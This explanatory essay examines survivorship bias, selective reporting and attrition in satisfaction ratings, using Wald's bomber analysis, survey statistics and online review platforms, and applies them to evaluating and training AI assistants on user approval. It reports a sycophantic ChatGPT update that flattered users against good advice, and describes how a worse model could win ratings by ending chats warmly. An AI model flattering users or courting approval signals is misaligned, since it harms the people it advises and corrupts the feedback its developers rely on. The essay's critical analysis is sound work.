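# Survivorship bias in satisfaction reports and its consequences for judging AI by user approval

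## The inference from user approval to user benefit

A satisfaction report is a user's expression of approval or disapproval of a product, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up, a vote or a survey answer. Companies that build AI assistants collect millions of these reports and use them both to train new versions and to measure how well an assistant serves its users. In both cases they infer benefit from approval, and that inference can be wrong even if every user reports honestly.

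Suppose 10,000 people have tried an assistant since its launch, and 4,000 of them still use it. Last month, 200 of those 4,000 each rated one answer, and 180 gave a thumbs-up. The company can truthfully say that 90% of its ratings were positive. But those ratings leave out the other 3,800 current users and the 6,000 people who stopped using the assistant. Some of those 6,000 got what they needed and left satisfied. Others got bad advice and went elsewhere, and the company can't tell from the ratings how many did.

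Getting from the 90% to the claim that the assistant benefits about nine in ten of the people who try it takes four premises:

1. The people who report resemble the present users.
2. The present users resemble everyone who tried the product.
3. Having chosen the product does not in itself raise the rating that a person gives it.
4. What the person has experienced so far tracks the benefit.

Narrower conclusions require fewer assumptions. If the company only wants to know whether its current users like the assistant, it can ignore the people who left. Comparing two versions of the assistant also requires fewer assumptions, because a distortion that adds the same amount to both ratings cancels out, unless one version is better at getting pleased users to press the button.

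If a premise is false, the 90% rating is not necessarily too high. Annoyed users may be the most likely to press a rating button, in which case the rating understates how satisfied the 4,000 users are. Determining whether the rating is too high or too low requires evidence about who reports and who leaves.

Companies act on this inference. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT on a small number of users, who appeared to like it, though some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, then began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the rollout. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of good advice. Although the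 users' approval was real, OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call". The weak premise seems to be that users' experience so far tracks benefit. Three months later, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it was working to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment.

### Wald's aircraft

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a filter, when passing depends on the quality being judged. The usual example comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American commanders noticed in 1943 that returning bombers had most of their holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they planned to armor the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told them to armor the engines, because the planes hit there were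 the ones that had not returned.

How much of this happened is uncertain. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Casselman found almost no source material beyond Wald's own technical memoranda and two short passages in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who ran the group. Neither passage mentions Wald. Casselman at first called most of the tale "plausible reconstruction", but softened that verdict in a postscript after the statistician Stephen Stigler pointed out another note by Wallis. In it, Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts where returning planes showed the most hits, and that Wald reasoned from the planes that were missing. Wallis wrote decades later, but his account supports the core of the story. No witness account supports the dramatic confrontation.

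Casselman also states that Wald wrote nothing about what the military should do, which is a little too strong. Wald ends the last worked example in his memoranda by remarking that such results can serve as "guides for locating protective armor". The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted the memoranda as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980).

What Wald certainly did was work out how to estimate the damage on planes that nobody could inspect. One of the examples, with invented numbers, runs as follows. Of 400 bombers on a mission, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Assume that only enemy fire brings planes down, and that a hit is equally dangerous however many the plane has already taken. Let *q* be the chance that a plane survives a single hit. The 68 planes that came back with one hit are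 then a fraction *q* of all the planes that took exactly one, so 68/*q* planes must have taken one hit. By the same reasoning 29/*q*² planes took two, and so on. Every plane that escaped fire came home, which leaves 160 that took at least one hit:

68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160

The solution is a *q* of about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of bringing the plane down.

Wald then asked which parts were the most vulnerable. The engines made up 26.9% of the plane's exposed area, so if fire fell evenly they should have received 26.9% of the hits. On the returning planes they had only 19.3%, or 39 holes out of 202, because some planes that took engine hits had crashed. The chance of surviving an engine hit is therefore 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or about 0.61. The same calculation for the fuselage, which had 34.6% of the area and 38.6% of the holes, gives 0.95. The returning planes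 had twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines, so someone who only counted holes would have armored the wrong part.

Wald's method works because he knew two things that did not come from the damage records of the returning planes. He knew how many planes had set out and what share of the total area each part occupied, which determined how the hits would have been distributed if every plane had returned. The company with 200 ratings probably knows how many people signed up, but it has no equivalent of the areas, because no independent source shows how opinion was distributed among the 10,000 people before most of them left.

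### Who is heard and what they say

Survivorship bias here means inferring from "90% of our ratings are positive" that "90% of the people who tried our assistant were happy with it". Two different filters separate these claims, and correcting for one does little to correct for the other.

Selective reporting occurs when satisfied and dissatisfied users are not equally likely to give a report. Suppose two people ask the assistant for a recipe. One is delighted and presses thumbs-up. The other finds the recipe useless and closes the window without rating it. Both return the next day, so the company has lost no users, but it has feedback only from the satisfied one. Missing ratings do not bias the results when they are unrelated to satisfaction, as when someone has never noticed the button.

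Attrition, the loss of users over time, biases satisfaction reports when dissatisfied users leave faster than satisfied ones. For example, a bookkeeper might try an AI assistant for a week, find several arithmetic errors and cancel. A later survey would miss the bookkeeper's opinion even if every remaining user replied. Attrition does not bias the reports when users leave for reasons unrelated to their satisfaction, such as a change of career.

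Post-purchase rationalization occurs when people rate an option more highly because they chose it. For example, someone might pay for a year of one of two about equally good assistants, then find its answers a little sharper than if an employer had assigned it. People also often choose a product because it suits them, and the part of a high rating that reflects a good fit is accurate rather than rationalization.

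Survivorship bias, selective reporting and attrition affect whose opinions a company receives, whereas post-purchase rationalization changes the opinions themselves. Wald never faced a problem like rationalization, since returning home does not change the number of holes in a plane. If the company could get an answer from all 10,000 people who tried its assistant, no opinions would be missing, but the ratings of people who had persuaded themselves that they had chosen well would be as inflated as before. Assigning assistants to people at random would remove the influence of choosing, but the company would still not hear from people who stayed silent or left.

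### The signals that AI companies collect

The most familiar signal of user approval comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) examines ChatGPT's version, which in 2023 also included a text box for comments and, when a user requested a second answer, a question about whether it was better, worse or the same. Only people using the product can reach the buttons, so people who have given up on it cannot give feedback through them. Users also cannot change a rating after submitting it, so someone who approves of advice and later learns it was wrong is still recorded as satisfied.

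Users press such buttons for very few answers. On Meta's AI chatbot, users can press and hold an answer to attach a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Hearts are more common in some kinds of conversation, including emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly. Counting hearts therefore gives those conversations more weight than, say, requests for spreadsheet help.

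In a side-by-side vote, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to do this. The best-known public venue is the website Arena, where anyone can enter a prompt and compare answers from two AI models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote, and votes cast with the names visible do not count toward the rankings. Hiding the names is a good defense against post-purchase rationalization, at least the kind based on brand loyalty, because voters do not know whether either answer comes from the product they pay for. It does not correct for who chooses to vote, and people vote before they have had a chance to act on either answer. Arena reports more than 82 million votes from over 700 million conversations, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though some of the site's modes do not offer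 a vote. Under its earlier name, LMArena, the site said that the votes had already changed how developers train their models and which ones they release.

A company selects the users it surveys, so it at least knows whom it asked. The figure to look for is the response rate, the share of users or conversations that yield a report. A survey can also reach former users if the company still has their addresses and they are willing to reply.

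Retention is the share of users who are still using a product after a given time. Unlike the other signals, it does not require users to press or answer anything, so selective reporting cannot affect it. Its connection to benefit is less clear. OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because it reasons that they come back to what is useful, but it also notes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. People also return out of habit or because their employer pays for the product.

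Meta's researchers used retention to check whether hearts were a useful signal. They counted users as retained if they were active between eight and fourteen days after first using the chatbot. When the proportion of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher; the same increase in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. Han and colleagues reasonably take this as support for using hearts as a proxy for satisfaction. The correlation also gives reason to doubt that present users resemble everyone who tried the product. If people who approve on the first day are more likely to be active in the second week, then second-week users are a more approving group than the people who first arrived. The differences are small, and the study does not establish that disapproval caused anyone to leave.

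All of these signals can be used to evaluate an assistant, and several are also used to train one. Preference data are records of which AI answers people approved of or preferred. In the standard procedure, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts approval by giving each answer a score. Training adjusts the scores so that the preferred answers come out higher. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The people comparing answers have traditionally been paid annotators who follow written guidelines and judge what the developer gives them, whether they like it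 or not. Han and colleagues added a reward model that learns from ordinary users. It predicts whether an answer will receive a heart, based on a million examples labeled 1 for a heart and 0 for none. An answer that a user hated and an answer that a user found excellent but did not react to are both labeled 0.

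## How missing reports bias an average

Suppose 70% of an AI assistant's 10,000 conversations in a week satisfy the user. Users rate 4% of the 7,000 satisfactory conversations and 1% of the 3,000 unsatisfactory ones, and they all rate honestly. The company then receives 280 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, so 90% of its 310 ratings are positive.

With the two rates reversed, users rate 1% of the satisfactory conversations, which gives 70 thumbs-up, and 4% of the unsatisfactory ones, which gives 120 thumbs-down. Of these 190 ratings, 37% are positive. The assistant's quality and its users' opinion of it are the same in both cases.

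### The odds formula

Let *q* be the share of conversations that satisfy the user, *r*₁ the rate at which users report on satisfactory conversations, and *r*₀ the rate at which they report on unsatisfactory ones. Out of *N* conversations the company should expect *Nqr*₁ positive ratings and *N*(1 − *q*)*r*₀ negative ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of approval, meaning the number of positive ratings for each negative one:

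observed odds = *q*/(1 − *q*) × *r*₁/*r*₀

The first factor is the true odds, so selective reporting multiplies the true odds by *r*₁/*r*₀. A true satisfaction share of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. If *r*₁/*r*₀ is 4, the reported odds are 9.33, which is 90% positive. If the ratio is 1/4, they are 0.58, which is 37% positive.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so a low response rate does not by itself bias the average. If users rated 3.1% of conversations of both kinds, about 70% of the ratings would be positive, with some variation due to chance. A high response rate does not necessarily remove the bias either. If a redesigned button made everyone ten times as likely to press it, the rates would rise to 40% and 10% and bring in 3,100 ratings, but 90% would still be positive. A redesign that added ten percentage points to each rate would remove most of the bias.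 The rates would be 14% and 11%, a ratio of only 1.27, and 75% of the ratings would be positive.

Missing reports also distort comparisons between two versions of an assistant. If *r*₁ is four times *r*₀ for both, a version that satisfies users in 70% of conversations gets 90% positive ratings and one that satisfies them in 80% gets 94%. The company would pick the better version but see an improvement of only 4 percentage points instead of 10. A new version that satisfies users in only 65% of conversations could even rank above the 70% version if it ended conversations so warmly that *r*₁ rose from 4% to 6%. In 10,000 conversations, it would receive 390 thumbs-up and 35 thumbs-down, or 92% positive. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn from the same distorted counts.

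The arithmetic does not determine whether *r*₁ or *r*₀ is larger, so the direction of the bias has to be measured for each product and probably for each kind of button.

### Missing not at random

Data are missing not at random when their absence depends on the value that would have been there. Customer ratings are a standard example. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, describe service platforms where the rating a customer would give affects whether they give one. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, treat ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI products the same way.

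The trouble with such data is that no analysis of the ratings alone can recover *q*. The company with 310 ratings knows that satisfied users rated 2.8% of all conversations and dissatisfied users rated 0.3%. In symbols, *qr*₁ = 0.028 and (1 − *q*)*r*₀ = 0.003. Those are two equations with three unknowns, and many combinations solve them:

| Share of conversations that satisfy the user | Reporting rate when satisfied | Reporting rate when dissatisfied |
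|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 97% | 2.9% | 10.0% |

Every row produces 280 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, apart from rounding. A company that announces 90% satisfaction is assuming, usually without noticing, that the row with equal reporting rates is the correct one.

More sophisticated modeling of the same ratings does not remove the problem. Morandi and Viswanathan ran a simulation with 10,232 AI answers, 62.5% of which GPT-4 had already graded as good. Their simulated users were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as to rate a good one, depending on the topic, and only 26% of the resulting ratings were positive. A statistical model that assumed equal reporting rates within each topic estimated the share of good answers at 36%, with a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 40%, which excluded the true share. A second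 model, which started from rough assumptions about how often pleased and annoyed users respond, estimated 55%. The two models fitted the ratings almost equally well, so someone who saw only the ratings would have had little reason to prefer the better one. Any correction therefore needs information from outside the ratings.

### Worst-case bounds

One response is to assume nothing about the users who left no rating and calculate the range of possible satisfaction rates, an approach the economist Charles Manski began developing in 1989. In the first case, 9,690 conversations have no rating. If all of them were unsatisfactory, users were satisfied in 280 of 10,000 conversations, or 2.8%. If all of them were satisfactory, the figure is 9,970, or 99.7%. We can conclude only that the true rate lies between these bounds. At each bound, one of the reporting rates in the table would reach 100%. With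 the rates reversed, the bounds are 0.7% and 98.8%.

In general, if *f* is the response rate and *p* is the share of ratings that are positive, the lower bound is *fp* and the upper bound is *fp* + (1 − *f*). The distance between them is 1 − *f*, the share of conversations with no rating. For star ratings, the lower bound is the average if every missing rating were one star, and the upper bound is the average if every missing rating were the maximum. By Chen and colleagues' formula, a product with an average rating of 4.6 stars out of 5 and a response rate of 3.1% has a true average between 1.1 and 4.99.

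Collecting more ratings at the same response rate does not narrow these bounds. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain even with unlimited data. Missing ratings are an identification problem because each new batch of conversations has them too. A higher response rate does narrow the bounds. The redesigned button that raised the rates to 40% and 10% left the average at 90%, but it would narrow the bounds to between 28% and 97%. To get them within ten percentage points of each other, the company would need ratings for nine in ten conversations.

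Businesses may object that a range of 3% to 99.7% is too wide to act on. Manski recounts that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down because the range of possible error was too wide to be useful. Manski replies that researchers should admit when the data do not support a sharper conclusion. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but the result is then only as believable as the assumptions.

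I think the bounds are most useful as a way of showing how much work an assumption is doing.

Suppose the company assumes that neither group is more than four times as likely to report as the other. The true odds then lie between 9.33/4 and 9.33 × 4, which puts satisfaction between 70% and 97%. A manager could use this range, but it is narrower only because of the assumed limit of four, which nothing in the ratings supports. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that, outside special cases, getting an exact answer from a survey with nonresponse requires untestable assumptions about the missing data.

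### Meng's identity

Worst-case bounds describe how wrong an average could be. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out what determines how wrong it actually is. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of an average is always the product of three quantities:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is again the response rate. Each of the 10,000 conversations has two scores: the first is 1 if the conversation satisfied the user and 0 if it did not, and the second is 1 if the user rated it and 0 if not. *ρ* is the correlation between the two scores, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the first, √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46.

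The derivation starts from the share of ratings that are positive, which is the share of conversations that are both rated and satisfactory divided by the response rate, or 0.028/0.031. Subtracting the true share, 0.7, leaves an error of (0.028 − 0.031 × 0.7)/0.031. The numerator is the covariance of the two scores, which equals *ρ* times their standard deviations, *σ* and √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the identity. Because the identity is pure algebra, it holds whatever people's reasons for reporting or staying silent, provided those who report give their real opinion.

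For the 310 ratings, *ρ* is about 0.079 and the middle term is about 5.6. The product of all three terms is 0.203, which is the gap between 90.3% and 70%. A correlation of 0.08, which most researchers would call negligible, produces an error of 20 percentage points here.

Meng converts such errors into an effective sample size, the number of answers drawn at random that would be equally accurate. A random sample of *n* answers typically misses by about *σ*/√*n*. With *n* = 5 that is 0.46/√5, or 20 percentage points, so the 310 ratings are about as accurate as 5 random answers. For yes-or-no outcomes there is a shortcut:

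effective sample size ≈ (*f*/(*r*₁ − *r*₀))² / (*q*(1 − *q*))

The first case gives (3.1/3)²/0.21, or about 5. With the rates reversed, the 190 ratings are worth as much as a random sample of about 2. This comparison slightly overstates their value, because the thumbs-up ratings come out too high every week. Random samples of five would sometimes come out too high and sometimes too low, so averaging many of them would bring the company close to 70%.

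The number of conversations does not appear in the shortcut, so more traffic at the same reporting rates does not help. With a million conversations, the company would have 31,000 ratings, 90% of them positive, and they would still be worth about 5 random answers. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error treats the ratings as a random sample, so the margin would still shrink from about ±3.4 percentage points for 310 ratings to about ±0.3 for 31,000. Meng calls this problem, in which more data makes people more likely to be misled, the Big Data Paradox.

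Large datasets can still be useful if they cover most of the population. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a survey that samples 1% of it and gets answers from 60% of those sampled. The records give the more accurate average unless the correlation between inclusion and outcome is more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. The proportion covered matters, and 310 ratings from 10,000 conversations cover only 3.1%.

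The company cannot calculate *ρ* from its ratings, because that requires comparing rated conversations with unrated ones. Calculating it also requires knowing the true average, and elections are one of the few settings where that eventually becomes known. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

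### The vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, a 2021 paper by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The largest survey, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 every two weeks. The third survey, run by the news outlet Axios and the polling company Ipsos, collected about 1,000 per round.

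By mid-May 2021 the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high, the Census survey 14 and the Axios–Ipsos poll about 4. The Facebook survey's margin of error was too small to see on the published graph, but its effective sample size in April was below 10. The Axios–Ipsos poll's 95% intervals were much wider and contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The official counts also had problems, including late reports from the states, but a 5% error in them would still leave the Facebook survey at least 14 points too high.

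The errors came partly from who answered. People without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points in the Facebook survey, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. The survey's weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily to make a sample resemble the population, did not adjust for education or race. But the Census survey adjusted for both and was still more than ten points off. Recruitment seems to have mattered more. Ipsos drew its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave internet access and tablets to members who had none at home. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Ipsos poll using only age and gender, to roughly imitate the Facebook method. The result was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Small surveys were not always accurate, however. Bradley and colleagues also checked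 three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from researchers on the Facebook survey, objects that Meng's correlation is a poor guide to a survey's quality because it does not separate sampling bias from other kinds of error and can rise without any change in who responds. Bradley and colleagues concede both points. Their figure for the correlation includes the effect of anything that makes an answer wrong, including the wording of the question, and the Axios–Ipsos poll worded its question differently from the other two. These are good reasons to be careful about the cause of the 17-point error, but they do not change its size, which comes from a direct comparison with the official count.

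The reply also defends the survey as a tool for tracking trends, which is how many companies use satisfaction ratings. The odds formula suggests that, even if reporting habits never change, a trend in the reports will have the right direction but the wrong size. With *r*₁ four times *r*₀, a rise in the true share from 5% to 20% appears as a rise from 17% to 50%, while a rise from 70% to 80% appears as one from 90% to 94%. The Facebook survey did exaggerate how fast vaccination was rising. Its ranking of the states had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking in March, but this had improved to 0.78 by May.

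Surveys in other countries also had large errors. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared a survey with a median of 25,000 responses and one with a median of 2,700. The larger overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average and the smaller by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys of vaccination among adults under 60 and found errors ranging from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 were too low, but most of the significant errors across all 34 were overestimates. Correcting later surveys for the bias measured that spring would have made many of them less accurate.

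## Who leaves a review on online platforms

Correcting a biased average requires information from outside the ratings. Online marketplaces have a lot of it because they record every sale, including those that nobody reviewed, and both eBay and Airbnb have worked with economists on their rating systems. Online reviews are therefore a good way to test whether the people who report resemble other users. According to most of the evidence, they do not. People with mild opinions are underrepresented almost everywhere, and people with complaints are also underrepresented on some sites.

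### The J-shaped distribution

For *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007) collected more than four million Amazon reviews of about 80,000 books, DVDs and videos. The average was close to four stars in each category, and over 70% of the reviews gave four or five. A chart of such ratings typically has a small bump at one star, a dip in the middle and a tall peak at five, so researchers call the distribution J-shaped. An average can mislead when ratings have this shape, because products that averaged three stars were mostly reviewed by people who thought them either excellent or poor.

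Hu and colleagues propose two causes. Acquisition bias arises because people mostly buy what they expect to like, so those who would dislike a product rarely get the chance to review it. Underreporting bias arises because buyers with moderate opinions are less likely to review a product than delighted or angry ones.

An invented example shows how the two biases reinforce each other. Suppose 10,000 people would give an album an average of three stars if they all heard it. The chance of buying it rises steadily from 20% for people who would give it one star to 100% for those who would give it five. Among buyers, 20% of those with strong opinions, who would give one or five stars, write a review, compared with 4% of those who would give two or four stars and 1% of those who would give three.

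| Stars | Everyone | Buyers | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 40 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 800 | 32 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2,400 | 24 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 64 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

If all 10,000 people had bought the album and reviewed it at the same rates, there would have been 200 reviews at each extreme and an average of exactly three. As long as fans and critics are equally numerous, the average stays the same even when moderate buyers do not leave reviews. But once acquisition bias has removed most of the critics, the lack of moderate reviews raises the average from 3.4 to 4.0.

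Only underreporting affects whether reviewers resemble users. The buyers' average of 3.4 is accurate for buyers and misleads only someone who wants to know how much other people would like the album.

To see what ratings look like when everyone reports, Hu and colleagues gave a pop CD to 66 students and asked them all to review it on a website resembling Amazon, and 60 did. Their average rating was 3.12 stars, compared with 3.54 for the same CD on Amazon. Only about 10% of the students gave one or five stars, while more than 60% of Amazon's reviewers did. The students who felt most strongly about the CD said they would be most willing to review it on Amazon.

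This evidence is suggestive, but the students had chosen neither the CD nor whether to review it, and either difference could explain the gap of 0.42 stars. Some of the gap could be post-purchase rationalization among Amazon's customers. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* reports a cleaner comparison, a randomized experiment in which some participants could decide whether to review their employer and others had to. The two sets of reviews had different distributions, even though the groups did not differ in how they had chosen their jobs. Offering relatively high pay for a review or appealing to the wish to help others reduced the difference.

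Shoppers seem to know that reviews are skewed. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) found that people try to correct for both biases by looking beyond the average rating, for example at how widely the ratings are spread, but do not correct enough.

### What silence reveals on eBay

The previous section showed that a company with only its users' ratings has two equations and three unknowns. eBay's ratings contained more information because buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) used these two-way ratings to estimate how many of the traders who left no rating were dissatisfied. They studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. Buyers commented on 68% of the sales and sellers on 77%, and about 99% of the comments on each side were positive.

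Buyers and sellers stayed silent on the same sales more often than chance would predict. If traders had stayed silent independently of each other and of how the sale went, about 7% of sales (32% × 23%) would have had no comment from either party, but 12% had none. Buyers said nothing in 26% of sales where the seller left a positive comment and in 71% where the seller left a negative one. A sale that goes badly for one party often goes badly for the other, so some of the traders who stayed silent were probably dissatisfied.

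Turning this pattern into an estimate takes assumptions. Dellarocas and Wood's simplest model makes three:

1. Each kind of experience matches one kind of comment: positive for satisfied traders, neutral for mildly dissatisfied ones and negative for very dissatisfied ones.
2. Traders either report their experience honestly or say nothing.
3. Whether traders comment depends on their own experience and not on what the other party has posted.

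When both parties comment, honest comments reveal both experiences. When only one comments, the other's experience remains hidden, but the silence still carries some information. Let *g*, *m* and *v* be the shares of sales in which the buyer was satisfied and the seller was satisfied, mildly dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Let *b* be the rate at which satisfied buyers comment, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ the rates at which the three groups of sellers do. Then:

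share with two positive comments = *g* × *b* × *s*₁

share with a positive comment from the buyer and silence from the seller = *b* × [*g*(1 − *s*₁) + *m*(1 − *s*₂) + *v*(1 − *s*₃)]

Each party can leave one of three types of comment or none, which gives 16 patterns and 16 such equations. The 15 unknowns are the frequencies of the nine combinations of experiences and three commenting rates for each party. Dellarocas and Wood found the values that made the observed counts most likely, and estimated that 81.5% of buyers were satisfied.

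The third assumption is doubtful, because traders could see each other's comments and may have returned a compliment out of courtesy. That would also make silences cluster, with no hidden dissatisfaction at all. To separate the two explanations, a second model adds the date of each comment and drops the third assumption. Disputes take time to settle, so comments about bad sales tend to arrive later than comments about good ones, and the timing helps to show what kind of sale it was. The second model gives these estimates for buyers:

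| Buyer's experience | Share of sales | Chance of commenting if the seller has not |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

Mildly disappointed buyers account for almost all of the gap between 99% and 79%, because very dissatisfied buyers were rare and usually commented. The 79% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 52% to 97%. Buyers who left negative comments complained most often that the item had never arrived, while half of the neutral comments were about the item's quality. Under the odds formula, the 99% and 79% figures imply that satisfied buyers were about 26 times as likely to comment as dissatisfied ones.

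The 95% interval for the share of satisfied buyers is narrow, from 78.3% to 79.6%, but it accounts only for chance, not for wrong assumptions. The assumption that buyers rate honestly may well be wrong. An earlier study by Fradkin and colleagues found that on Airbnb, a short-term home rental site, 20% of guests who privately said they would not recommend a host still gave a favorable public rating. If eBay's buyers did the same, the model counted some dissatisfied buyers as satisfied. But some buyers stay silent for reasons that have little to do with disappointment. About four in five of the sellers' negative comments concerned buyers who never paid, and a buyer who backed out has nothing to review. Dellarocas and Wood also had nothing like the official vaccination counts to check their result against. There is strong evidence that 99% was too high, but weaker evidence that the right figure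 was 79%.

### Retaliation and courtesy

Fear of retaliation was a popular explanation for eBay's positive ratings, and the timing of comments supports it. Dellarocas and Wood estimate that very dissatisfied buyers became about 2.5 times as likely to comment at any given moment once the seller had posted a positive comment. Sellers could comment only once, so the buyer could then complain without fear of retaliation. But a positive comment from the seller cut mildly dissatisfied buyers' rate of commenting to about a third, presumably because they did not want to repay it with a lukewarm rating.

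In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) studied 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries and found that buyers and sellers were more likely to leave feedback when the other party did. About 70% of buyers and about 70% of sellers left feedback. If they had acted independently, both would have done so in about 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Sellers left feedback 87% of the time after the buyer had, but only 51% when the buyer had not.

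When both parties to an eBay sale left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who responded to a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day, whereas those who gave a negative rating after receiving a positive one took about three days. This order and speed suggest retaliation, since shared unhappiness with a bad sale would not explain either. Retaliation could also help the seller, because eBay removed ratings if both parties agreed to withdraw them, and a buyer with a fresh negative rating had a reason to agree.

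Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on two solutions. One was to hide both parties' ratings until neither could react to the other's. The other, which eBay adopted in 2007, let buyers give sellers additional ratings that sellers could not answer with ratings of their own. Bolton and colleagues also warned against removing every opportunity to reciprocate. Satisfied traders commented partly out of courtesy, so without reciprocity eBay's feedback might have overrepresented complaints instead of underrepresenting them.

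From July 2014, Airbnb hid guests' and hosts' reviews of each other until both had written one or 14 days had passed. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, tested this design in an experiment. Hiding reviews increased their number, partly because people were curious about what the other party had written. It also reduced retaliation and lowered ratings, but the more critical ratings did not reduce adverse selection, the tendency of poor sellers to thrive when buyers cannot identify them. On eBay, by contrast, the economist Maryam Saeedi and co-authors observed that the overall quality of the marketplace improved after the company stopped sellers from using negative feedback to retaliate against buyers.

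### Counting silence against a seller

Dellarocas and Wood recommended that eBay publish the number of sales that received no feedback. The economists Chris Nosko and Steve Tadelis included those sales in a seller's score. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) gives their example of two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative. eBay's usual formula gives both a score of 99%. The first seller made 120 sales and the second made 150, so dividing positive ratings by all sales gives scores of 82.5% and 66%.

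Nosko and Tadelis (2015) tested the measure in a controlled experiment on eBay. The site showed higher-scoring sellers more prominently in search results to randomly chosen buyers, and those buyers were more likely to return and buy again. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a correlation between silence and bad sales.

The measure can show that one seller is probably worse than another, but not how many of the 50 silent customers were unhappy. Even the ranking is reliable only if satisfied customers are about equally likely to comment on every seller, which is not quite true. Dellarocas and Wood found that buyers were less likely to comment on sellers with higher feedback scores, whether the sale had gone well or badly. Counting silence would therefore make these sellers look somewhat worse than they are.

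### The missing middle

Studies of other websites also suggest that people with mild opinions are the least likely to write reviews. In *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2019) concluded that ratings are extreme mainly because people with extreme experiences are more likely to review them. The published version, *The polarity of online reviews* (2020), uses more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and more cautiously calls this tendency "an important driver". Ratings were more extreme on platforms whose customers were more selective about what they reviewed.

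It is less clear why people with mild opinions stay silent. They may gain less from sharing their views, or forget sooner. In *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (2019), Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin tested these explanations with a European travel website. The website normally emailed customers a request for a hotel review the day after they returned. For the experiment, it randomly assigned customers to receive the first email one, two, five or nine days after returning. The data covered 189,842 bookings and 35,238 reviews.

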